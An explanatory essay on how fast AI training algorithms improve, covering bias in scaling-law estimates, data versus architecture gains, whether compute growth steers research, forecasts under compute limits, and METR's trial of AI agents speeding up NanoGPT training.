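$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}(Y - Y_0) - \beta\varepsilon$$

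where $L$ is loss, $D$ is the amount of training data, $B$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is how much better a laboratory's methods are than the trend for that year. The rate of progress is $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$. Analysts cannot observe $\varepsilon$, so they leave it out.

If the laboratories with the most data also have the best methods, the regression attributes some of the gains from better methods to data. It then overestimates $\beta$ and underestimates the rate of progress. The bias is reversed if laboratories with better methods use less data. Whitfill considers both plausible, since a company with strong data engineering may also be good at algorithms, but a company that is already ahead because of its methods has less need for a huge dataset.

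To see how large the error might be, Whitfill simulated results using the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, with true progress set at 45 per cent a year. The regression estimated progress at 16.5 per cent a year when data and the quality of methods had a correlation of 0.5, and at 93 per cent when the correlation was −0.5. These figures depend on how much laboratories are assumed to differ, and Whitfill warns against taking the exact values too seriously.

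Experimental evidence suggests that the error could be even larger. According to Whitfill, experiments that kept the algorithm fixed put $\beta$ at about 0.37, while the 2024 study estimated about 0.04. The ratio implies that the study overstated the rate of progress about ninefold, which would reduce its headline figure from 2.8× a year to about 12 per cent a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the two values could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributed the gap to the sizes of the models in its data. Using 0.28 instead of 0.37, the exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues originally published for data, would give a factor of seven.

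Ho, of Epoch AI, calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own estimate. He still thinks efficiency improves several-fold a year, partly because different estimation methods show rapid progress and partly because of direct comparisons between models, such as GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b. Those comparisons do not rely on the assumption that Whitfill criticises, but they involve very few models.

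The bias concerns the amount of progress, not its direction, but it arises from how laboratories choose their budgets. Whitfill expects laboratories to decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods do in small experiments, which is reverse causation within a single laboratory.

Whitfill proposes a remedy: assign compute or algorithms at random, or find an outside event that changes a laboratory's compute without changing the quality of its algorithms. If the induced-innovation hypothesis is true, researchers would eventually respond to the new budget by changing their algorithms, so the remedy would work only in the months before they did.

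### Gains from better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At the 10× a year that Ho favours, efficiency would have improved about a millionfold between them, and he doubts that their designs explain such a large gain. Beren Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025) objects to calling all gains not explained by compute "algorithmic", and attributes most of them to better data. Ho agrees that better data probably explains most of the gains, but he isn't sure the numbers support this.

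Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training models with different combinations of design and data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published recipe and one public collection of text to represent the state of the art. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to select the most useful pages. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

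With $10^{19}$ FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer model recipe by 3.7. Data therefore supplied about two-thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying the two factors gives 44, but models with both the newest recipe and the newest data improved only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57× a year. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a model effect to a data effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores, but this does not mean that the savings in compute multiply.

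The balance may be different in large models, since GPT-3 used about 30,000 times as much compute as the biggest of these runs. Patel and Han point out that a small model can learn only a limited amount and needs carefully chosen text, whereas a large one can use lower-quality text. They also think that the compute savings understate what model research achieved. Much of that research made larger training runs possible by preventing instability or easing limits on memory and bandwidth, and those improvements help little in a model too small to have these problems.

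The usual definition of algorithmic progress includes better data, so the hypothesis could still hold if larger budgets led people to improve their data. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens, while DeepSeek-V3 trained on about 15 trillion, and nobody would have prepared that much text without the compute to train on it. Developers also need compute to generate synthetic text, and they need a large trained model before they can distil it into a smaller one.

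Filtering is a weaker case. If it helps large models less, researchers have less reason to work on it as compute budgets grow, and a laboratory short of compute would have more reason to do so. The hypothesis therefore predicts that larger budgets shift data research away from selecting text and toward collecting or generating it. Patel and Han cannot test this prediction because most of their collections are selections from the same web crawl and they did not study synthetic data.

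### What the estimates count

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as progress. In the LessWrong post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that Epoch AI's eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of its method. He bases this on Gundlach and colleagues' finding that much of the measured progress comes from a few inventions whose gains grow with scale. He guesses that, apart from the transformer and the corrected rule for dividing compute, changes to the core learning algorithm have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models.

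His guess in the first version of the post was 3× to 5×, and he raised it after readers objected. One reader listed many methods from recent DeepSeek and Moonshot models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. A member of that team replied that they had deliberately left out methods from after mid-2023, such as Muon, to match the period of Epoch AI's estimate. Another reader pointed out that Epoch AI's data include models of many sizes from 2018 onward, which should in principle let a regression separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms, but accepted that the close correlation between compute and time makes the result very noisy.

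A third exchange concerned Gopher, a model DeepMind trained in 2021. Gopher matches two families of 2023 models on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, with about a tenth of their compute. The reader who raised this saw it as a large gain without distillation or synthetic data, but could not identify the algorithm responsible. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books. Whatever the reason, an older model that needs less compute than newer ones for the same score is hard to reconcile with a formula in which efficiency depends only on the date.

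The dispute also revealed a kind of research that larger budgets may encourage but that estimates of algorithmic progress leave out. Suppose a laboratory uses 60 per cent of its chips' theoretical speed, buys more chips, and finds that communication delays reduce this to 40 per cent. Its engineers then restore it to 60 per cent. This is a 1.5-fold improvement, but an outsider sees only more compute at the same utilisation, so the improvement is recorded as compute growth. One reader's figures suggest that this is common. Utilisation was 30 per cent on a single chip in a 2019 system and 38 to 43 per cent on 16,000 chips for Llama 3.1.

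The measured gain also depends on the direction of the comparison. Ho (2024), in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, asks whether an analyst should calculate how much more compute old methods need to match new models, or how much less new methods need to match old models. When gains depend on scale, the two calculations can give different answers for the same invention. In the earlier example, the new method is 10 times as efficient when the old one would use $10^{20}$ FLOP and 100 times as efficient when the old one would use $10^{24}$. The new method needs $10^{19}$ FLOP to match an old model trained with $10^{20}$, a tenfold gain. The old method needs $10^{24}$ FLOP to match a new model trained with $10^{22}$, a hundredfold gain.

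### Progress in 2025

Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. This is hard to explain if compute drives algorithmic progress, because existing methods cannot yield larger gains from larger training runs when the runs have barely grown. Ho thinks better data is a more likely explanation than scale-dependent methods, though he notes that the two can overlap.

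Developers can change how they use training compute a great deal even when the total stays flat. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute to train each year's model, with 1 unit going to reinforcement learning in the first year and 20 in the second. Compute for reinforcement learning has grown 20-fold with no change in the total. Something like this may have happened in 2025. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as still catching up with the compute available in May of that year, and says progress might slow once it has caught up.

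Reasoning models also use more compute to answer each question, which isn't counted as training compute. If one model matches another's score with half the training compute but ten times the compute per answer, the standard measure shows a twofold improvement in algorithms. Ho's survey includes an estimate that early reasoning models gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute.

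This affects estimates of how fast the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this fall catch-up progress and finds a median of 16× a year. In the online discussion of the estimate, its defender agreed that training compute had been a good proxy for cost until reasoning models changed this.

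Compute for experiments may have grown too. OpenAI's overall compute budget kept growing in 2025, and so did the world's stock of chips. Researchers could therefore test more ideas and expect larger budgets later, even while final training runs stayed about the same size.

The 2025 record therefore counts against the realisation effect as an explanation of that year's gains, at least in pre-training. It is much weaker evidence about the other two effects. Even the conclusion about the realisation effect is provisional, because Cunningham and colleagues describe data on training compute since 2024 as scarce. The hypothesis also risks becoming impossible to refute, because some kind of compute grew in almost every year. A test should therefore specify in advance which kind matters and when researchers would be expected to respond.

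### A test of the direction effect

A good test of induced innovation needs an event that changes some laboratories' chip supply for reasons unrelated to their algorithms. It also needs a record of what researchers worked on before and after the event, and a comparison group of similar laboratories that the event did not affect. Export controls are one such event. A factory accident or shipping delay that affected only some customers would also work, and would involve fewer political changes.

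The record should consist of dated project proposals and staff assignments, including those for failed projects. Published papers are less suitable, partly because they often appear long after researchers chose the topic. Independent reviewers would need to classify each proposal by whether its expected gain grows with compute, without knowing which laboratory wrote it or whether it predates the event. Where possible, they could check their judgement by testing the method on small models of several sizes.

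Let $s$ be the share of research time that goes to methods whose gains should grow with scale. The estimated effect of the event is then

$$\left(s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}}\right)_{\text{affected}} - \left(s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}}\right)_{\text{comparison}}$$

If the share falls from 50 to 35 per cent in laboratories that lose chips and rises from 50 to 55 per cent in the others, the estimated effect is a fall of 20 percentage points. Using shares keeps a laboratory's growth from looking like a change of direction. Subtracting the comparison group's change removes trends that affect both groups, such as a discovery that makes one kind of method easier to find.

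The comparison would still have two problems. A laboratory that had stockpiled chips might also change its research because it expected a shortage later, which would make the comparison understate the effect. A shortage also reduces the compute available for experiments, so researchers might abandon large-scale methods because they could no longer test them, not because they expected smaller final training runs.

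A laboratory could avoid both problems by running an experiment. It could give every team the same compute for experiments, but randomly assign some teams to improve a planned small model and others a planned large one. This differs from the experiment Cunningham and colleagues propose for measuring σ, which would vary each team's compute at random. If the teams working toward the large model proposed more methods whose gains grow with scale, differences in staff, date or ability to run experiments could not explain it. This result would still show only how researchers respond to a manager's instructions, which may influence them more than a general expectation that budgets will grow.

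No existing dataset has everything needed for the test. Whitfill and Wu's panel includes DeepSeek, which the export controls affected, and three laboratories outside China, but it records spending and staff rather than research topics. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, after the first controls, so there is no earlier period for comparison. Jin and colleagues' study of the controls comes closer, since it has an outside event, a record of topics and a comparison country. Using it for the test would require replacing counts with shares and sorting papers by how each method's gain changes with compute. The second change is needed because the study's present topics, such as memory and inference, mix methods that help most in large models with methods that help at any size.

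## What would happen to algorithmic progress if compute stopped growing

Compute could stop growing if developers run short of electricity, chips or money, or if governments limit it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Whether algorithms would keep improving without more compute depends on why so much past progress came from methods whose benefits grow with scale.

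Cunningham and colleagues give two explanations for why good algorithms have needed scale. Good algorithms may inherently need it, in which case progress would stall if compute stopped growing. Or growth in compute may have led researchers to algorithms that need scale, in which case they would look for ones that need less compute once growth stopped. Only the second explanation involves induced innovation, and the experiments on LSTMs and transformers fit both.

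### Two models of fixed compute

The conventional model, $C = A \cdot T$, and Cunningham and colleagues' extreme alternative, $C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$, give different results when algorithms improve but compute does not grow.

| Algorithms ($A$) | Compute ($T$) | Capability if $C = A \cdot T$ | Capability if $C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
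| 200 | 200 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

Doubling $A$ doubles capability in the conventional model, but in the alternative model it has no effect until compute, $T$, also grows. If compute stays fixed at 100, capability in the alternative model can never exceed $T^2$, or 10,000.

Even in the alternative model, progress might continue for a while after compute stopped growing. If $A$ were only 40 when $T$ stopped at 100, capability would be 4,000, and better algorithms could still raise it 2.5-fold. Forethought similarly describes each increase in compute as opening a new pool of methods that researchers then take time to explore. On this view it matters when compute stops growing, and Forethought suggests that researchers with $10^{32}$ FLOP might find many algorithms that were unavailable at $10^{27}$. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* likewise notes that, if gains depend on scale, better algorithms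 could add much more capability at a large fixed budget than at a small one.

In the alternative model, the usual estimate of algorithmic efficiency, $C/T$, equals $T$ whenever $A$ exceeds $T$. This is why it could rise tenfold without any research in the earlier example. If compute stopped growing, the estimate would stop rising too, and an analyst would report no algorithmic progress even if researchers worked exactly as before.

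The largest model in the LSTM experiments had 29 million parameters, which is too small to support Cunningham and colleagues' claim that the experiments show "conclusively" that the conventional model is wrong. Ho and colleagues also got a different result from historical data when they fitted versions of their formula in which the scaling exponents changed over time. The estimated changes were tiny, and a version with only this kind of progress predicted the data about as poorly as one with no algorithmic progress. But compute also rose over time in that data, so the regression could easily have attributed gains from scale to the passage of time.

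### Would researchers find frugal methods?

Cunningham and colleagues support the second explanation with a thought experiment about a world in which researchers know exactly which designs would produce superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) but have too little compute to use them efficiently. One possible reason we don't live in that world is that researchers have no incentive to look for designs they lack the compute to use, and could not confirm that such designs worked. If so, the methods known at any time will mostly suit the compute budgets of that time, and they are a poor guide to what researchers would find if budgets were fixed.

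However, some people, such as university researchers and companies that run models on phones, have had good reasons for years to look for methods that need little compute, and they have not made rapid progress at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms for training runs of about $10^{16}$ FLOP may have become only 20 times as efficient over roughly a decade, whereas Moore's law would make hardware 32 times as efficient in ten years. This supports the first explanation but is not decisive, because the people working at that scale have had far fewer resources than the leading laboratories.

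The rate of progress would also depend on how many researchers could change direction. Suppose 60 of a laboratory's 100 researchers work on methods for larger future runs, and 40 work on methods that help at the present size. Past progress at a fixed size reflects the work of those 40. If compute stopped growing and the other 60 joined them, effort on present-size methods would rise 2.5-fold. Progress would rise by less than that if the best ideas had already been found, but it could still exceed the historical rate at fixed compute.

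Methods that save compute are also easier to test, because a laboratory can try a method meant for models of the present size without guessing how it would perform in larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute would make scale-dependent methods harder to discover as well as less useful, because such methods can seem to help only a little, or even to do harm, in small models.

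In Acemoglu's model, with compute fixed and staff and data growing, researchers would work to make compute more productive only if the elasticity of substitution between compute and the other two inputs is below 1. If it is above 1, they would gain more by making staff and data more productive.

### The estimated returns to research

Forecasts of self-improving AI depend on the returns to research effort, $g_A/g_R$. Cunningham and colleagues estimate both growth rates at about 3× a year, which gives a return of $\ln 3/\ln 3 = 1$.

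Some of the threefold growth in efficiency may have needed no new research. In the earlier example, growing compute alone made an existing method's advantage grow 1.42× a year. If that accounts for part of the measured 3×, new research contributed only $3/1.42$, or about 2.1× a year, and the estimated return becomes

$$\frac{\ln 3 - \ln 1.42}{\ln 3} \approx 0.68$$

The numerator falls by about a third. This correction is appropriate for data that cover the change from LSTMs to transformers, because 1.42× is close to the rate at which the gap between the two architectures widens. The correction would be much smaller in a period when everyone used transformers with similar scaling exponents.

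Forethought's calculation gives a somewhat larger correction. By its estimate, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months when compute grew, but every 13 months with compute held at $10^{18}$ FLOP. The slower rate is about 1.9× a year, which would reduce the return to 0.58. Nearly all of the progress at fixed compute came from inventing the transformer, so even 0.58 would be too high without another invention of that size.

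Lower returns make it harder for automated research to accelerate itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, acceleration sustains itself if

$$r \times e \times k > 1$$

where $r$ is the return to research effort, $e$ is the proportional increase in effort from one more point of AI capability, and $k$ is the number of points gained per proportional increase in algorithmic efficiency. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and estimate $k$ at 6.5. At that value, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

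If $r$ is 1, acceleration sustains itself when one more point of capability raises research effort by more than 15 per cent. If $r$ is 0.68, the threshold is about 23 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of the actual increase is 9 per cent, which is below both thresholds, but they think it is growing. The estimate relies on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely to be an overestimate. If the increase reached 18 per cent, a forecaster using the uncorrected return of 1 would predict self-sustaining acceleration, but one using the corrected return of 0.68 would not.

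The estimate of $k$ has a similar problem because it assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as a proportional increase in compute would. In the model with $C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$, once $A$ exceeds $T$, better algorithms no longer raise capability and $k$ is zero, so automated research could not sustain acceleration on fixed compute, however productive it became. If researchers turned to frugal methods, better algorithms would raise capability again. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think rapid self-improvement might still be feasible on fixed compute, but only through directed technical change.

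### Compute as an input to research

Correcting the numerator does not account for the compute that researchers use for experiments, which is part of $g_R$. In the earlier example of threefold growth in effort, staff made up a third of spending and grew 2.5× a year. If experiment compute stopped growing and the shares stayed the same, effort would grow only $2.5^{1/3} \approx 1.36$× a year.

Efficiency would eventually grow 1.36× a year instead of 3× if the return were 1, or about 1.23× if it were 0.68. Most of the slowdown in this example happens because experiment compute stops growing, which would slow progress even if every method's gain were the same at every scale. The slowdown would be worse if researchers could not easily substitute other inputs for compute.

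The result changes if effort depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. At recent growth rates, a laboratory can run a third fewer of these experiments each year. If training runs and experiment compute both stopped growing, the number of these experiments would stay the same. Researchers could run more of them than if the trends had continued, although the models they were trying to improve would be smaller.

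A laboratory could also train larger models for a while by using chips it had reserved for experiments. If final training runs use a tenth of its research and development compute, it could make them up to ten times larger without buying more chips, but a tenfold increase would leave no compute for experiments.

### Forecasts with slower compute growth

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated the effect of slower compute growth, though not of a complete stop. They forecast AI systems' time horizon, a measure developed by METR. A system has a one-month time horizon at 50 per cent reliability if it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person a month.

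They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, $A \cdot T$, and that algorithms improve according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

where $E$ is experiment compute. The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much extra compute speeds up discovery, and $\beta$ sets how much harder further improvement becomes as algorithms get better. Researchers do not appear in the equation, so it rules out by assumption any acceleration from automating their work.

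If experiment compute grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at $\lambda/\beta$ times the same rate. Suppose training and experiment compute both grow at the rate $g$. Effective compute then grows at

$$g + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g = \left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

and the growth of the time horizon is proportional to this. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the equation, the reduction was still about 45 per cent.

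They checked the relationship between compute and time horizon in two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the training methods were nearly the same but compute varied. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation, or 95 per cent after they adjusted for models trained with an inefficient balance of parameters and data. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores instead of measuring them directly, and they do not consider the evidence decisive.

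The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, as reported in the press, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as they would if the 2019–2025 trend continued. At 80 per cent reliability, they would reach it seven years later than on that trend. The delays are longer for more distant milestones because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown.

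Whitfill and colleagues also found tentative evidence that each increase in compute adds proportionally less to the time horizon in larger models. When they accounted for this, the projected delay in reaching a one-week time horizon at 50 per cent reliability grew from two years to seven.

If compute stopped growing, their formula implies that the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would fall gradually to zero. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and efficiency has been growing threefold a year. With fixed compute, researchers would add the same absolute amount to efficiency ($A$) each year. Efficiency would be about 2.1 times its starting level after one year and 6.5 times after five, compared with 243 times if threefold growth had continued. In the version with human researchers, their parameter estimates and staff growth of 1.6× a year imply that the time horizon would eventually double about every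 five years, compared with every seven months over 2019–2025.

Progress would fade much more slowly if $\beta$ were close to zero, because constant effort would then keep producing the same percentage gains. This may be true of the NanoGPT speedrun, where each 1 per cent improvement took roughly the same effort, though METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The contestants also had little need for more experiment compute, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

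Whitfill and colleagues do not model researchers' choice of direction, and they treat a gain in efficiency as equally valuable at every scale. The slowdown could be worse than they forecast if past gains depended on growing training runs, or milder if researchers turned to methods that need less compute.

### How quickly research could change direction

The car industry offers evidence on how quickly firms redirect their research. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion et al., 2016) used patents from 80 countries to compare research on combustion engines ("dirty") and on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles ("clean"). Firms that faced higher tax-inclusive fuel prices produced more clean inventions and fewer dirty ones.

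Firms with a history of work on combustion engines tended to continue it, and the kind of research going on around firms also influenced them. Because of this effect, which economists call path dependence, a change in prices may take a long time to redirect an industry that has built up a lot of knowledge about the old technology.

Engineers at AI laboratories know how to train large transformers on large clusters, and their chips and software suit that work. If a method that used less compute needed a different kind of chip, designing that chip would take two to three years by Hooker's estimate.

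But AI research could change direction faster than car research. A new training method usually needs no new factory, and researchers can test many ideas in small runs within hours or days. More of the existing knowledge would also stay useful. A better fuel injector is useless in an electric car, but a laboratory with fixed compute would still want transformers. Muon helped both the speedrun's small model and models with a trillion parameters. Nobody has measured how long a large laboratory would take to change direction.

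The effect would also depend on how long laboratories expected the limit to last. A laboratory that thought compute would start growing again in two years might keep working on large-scale methods to be ready. It would have a much stronger reason to change its research if it thought the limit was permanent.

### Limits on the size of training runs

Some proposed international agreements would stop training compute from growing. One that Forethought discusses would limit training runs to $10^{24}$ FLOP. It would also restrict algorithmic research, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After five years at that rate, a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP would achieve what took about $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP at the start. Forethought's calculation implies a rate of 1.9× a year if compute is fixed, in which case the same run would achieve what took only about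 $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP at the start.

Forethought concludes that a limit on training runs would work better than its supporters thought, and that restrictions on research would be less necessary. This conclusion relies on the first explanation, that good algorithms inherently need scale. But the rate of algorithmic progress at fixed compute comes from a period when leading laboratories had growing budgets and little reason to improve small training runs. A binding limit would give all of them that reason, so algorithms might improve faster under the limit than they did before at the same scale.

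Forethought is also sceptical of plans that would let compute grow while slowing algorithmic research, because larger runs make it easier to notice methods whose advantage grows with scale. If researchers had never found the transformer, even a badly built one might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM at today's scale, which would be hard to miss.

A compute limit on only one developer would have a different effect, because others would still be inventing methods with growing budgets. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer whose spending on training compute stays constant with one whose spending grows exponentially. Both receive the same yearly improvements in hardware and algorithms. The gap between them eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of test questions answered correctly, but it can last forever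 on a measure without one, such as the time horizon.

If gains depend on scale, the two developers would not benefit equally from the same algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from Gundlach and colleagues of 1.5× a year at small scale and 2.5× at frontier scale. Over five years, these compound to about 8× and 98×. The gap on a benchmark with an upper limit would still eventually close, but later than if both developers improved at the same rate.

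### Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips

AI systems that did research might be faster than people at finding methods that need less compute. A laboratory could redirect them with new instructions instead of hiring or retraining people, and could have them test many ideas in small models. Their judgement also seems to be improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its Claude Mythos Preview model made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025.

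But automated researchers also need compute. If a laboratory has 100 units of compute for research and uses 30 to run them, 70 remain for experiments. Doubling the number of automated researchers would leave only 40. Better inference methods could reduce the compute needed to run them, but they would still need experiments to test their ideas.

Automated researchers might also improve only some parts of training. Suppose two parts of a training run each use half of its compute, and automated researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduced that part's compute to zero, the run would still need half as much compute as before. Efficiency would double, but it could not improve further until somebody improved the other part. Cunningham and colleagues expect automated research to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making finished models run faster, and to help less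 in designing new architectures.

In July 2026, METR had AI agents try to speed up NanoGPT training without human help. It gave each of six models 32 H100 GPUs and up to $10,000 to cover experiments and the agent's own running costs. The agents started from a record of about 86 seconds set in March 2026. METR compared their progress with its estimate that human contestants need about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent improvement.

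Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress. Their apparent gains came from random variation in training time and disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 cut training time by about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 per cent, equivalent to one or two typical human contributions.

METR summarises these results with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that budget. The horizon was about $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8. These figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If human researchers had to spend only $1,000 to achieve a 1 per cent improvement, both horizons would be below $200. At $10,000, they would be about $9,400 and $14,400.

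Cunningham and colleagues describe the agents' performance as roughly levelling off after a few thousand dollars of spending, and take this as a sign that returns to automated research diminish quickly. In METR's slightly more favourable description, the newer models kept improving into the thousands of dollars, and each doubling of spending brought a roughly similar gain. Returns still diminish quickly in that case, because each gain costs twice as much as the last, but the agents had not reached a fixed limit.

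How the agents spent the money matters more for a world with fixed compute. Experiments accounted for about 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. The two human contestants METR interviewed had set 25 records between them, and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs for all of theirs. They said contestants often developed ideas on a single GPU. The agents therefore used far more compute to find each saving. METR attributes part of this to its own set-up, which gave the agents continuous access to the GPUs. It expects a better set-up to cost less, but doubts that it would increase the largest improvement the agents could reach.

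The agents' discoveries were mostly small adjustments to existing methods. The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70 per cent of the ideas good enough to accept, and singled out GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models. A move to frugal AI would probably need more general inventions.

The test covered a single, heavily optimised problem, and agents had contributed to the record it started from, so some of the easiest improvements may already have been made. It also measured only agents working alone. People who chose the ideas themselves and used agents to run experiments and write code might do better than people or agents working separately, but METR has not yet measured this.
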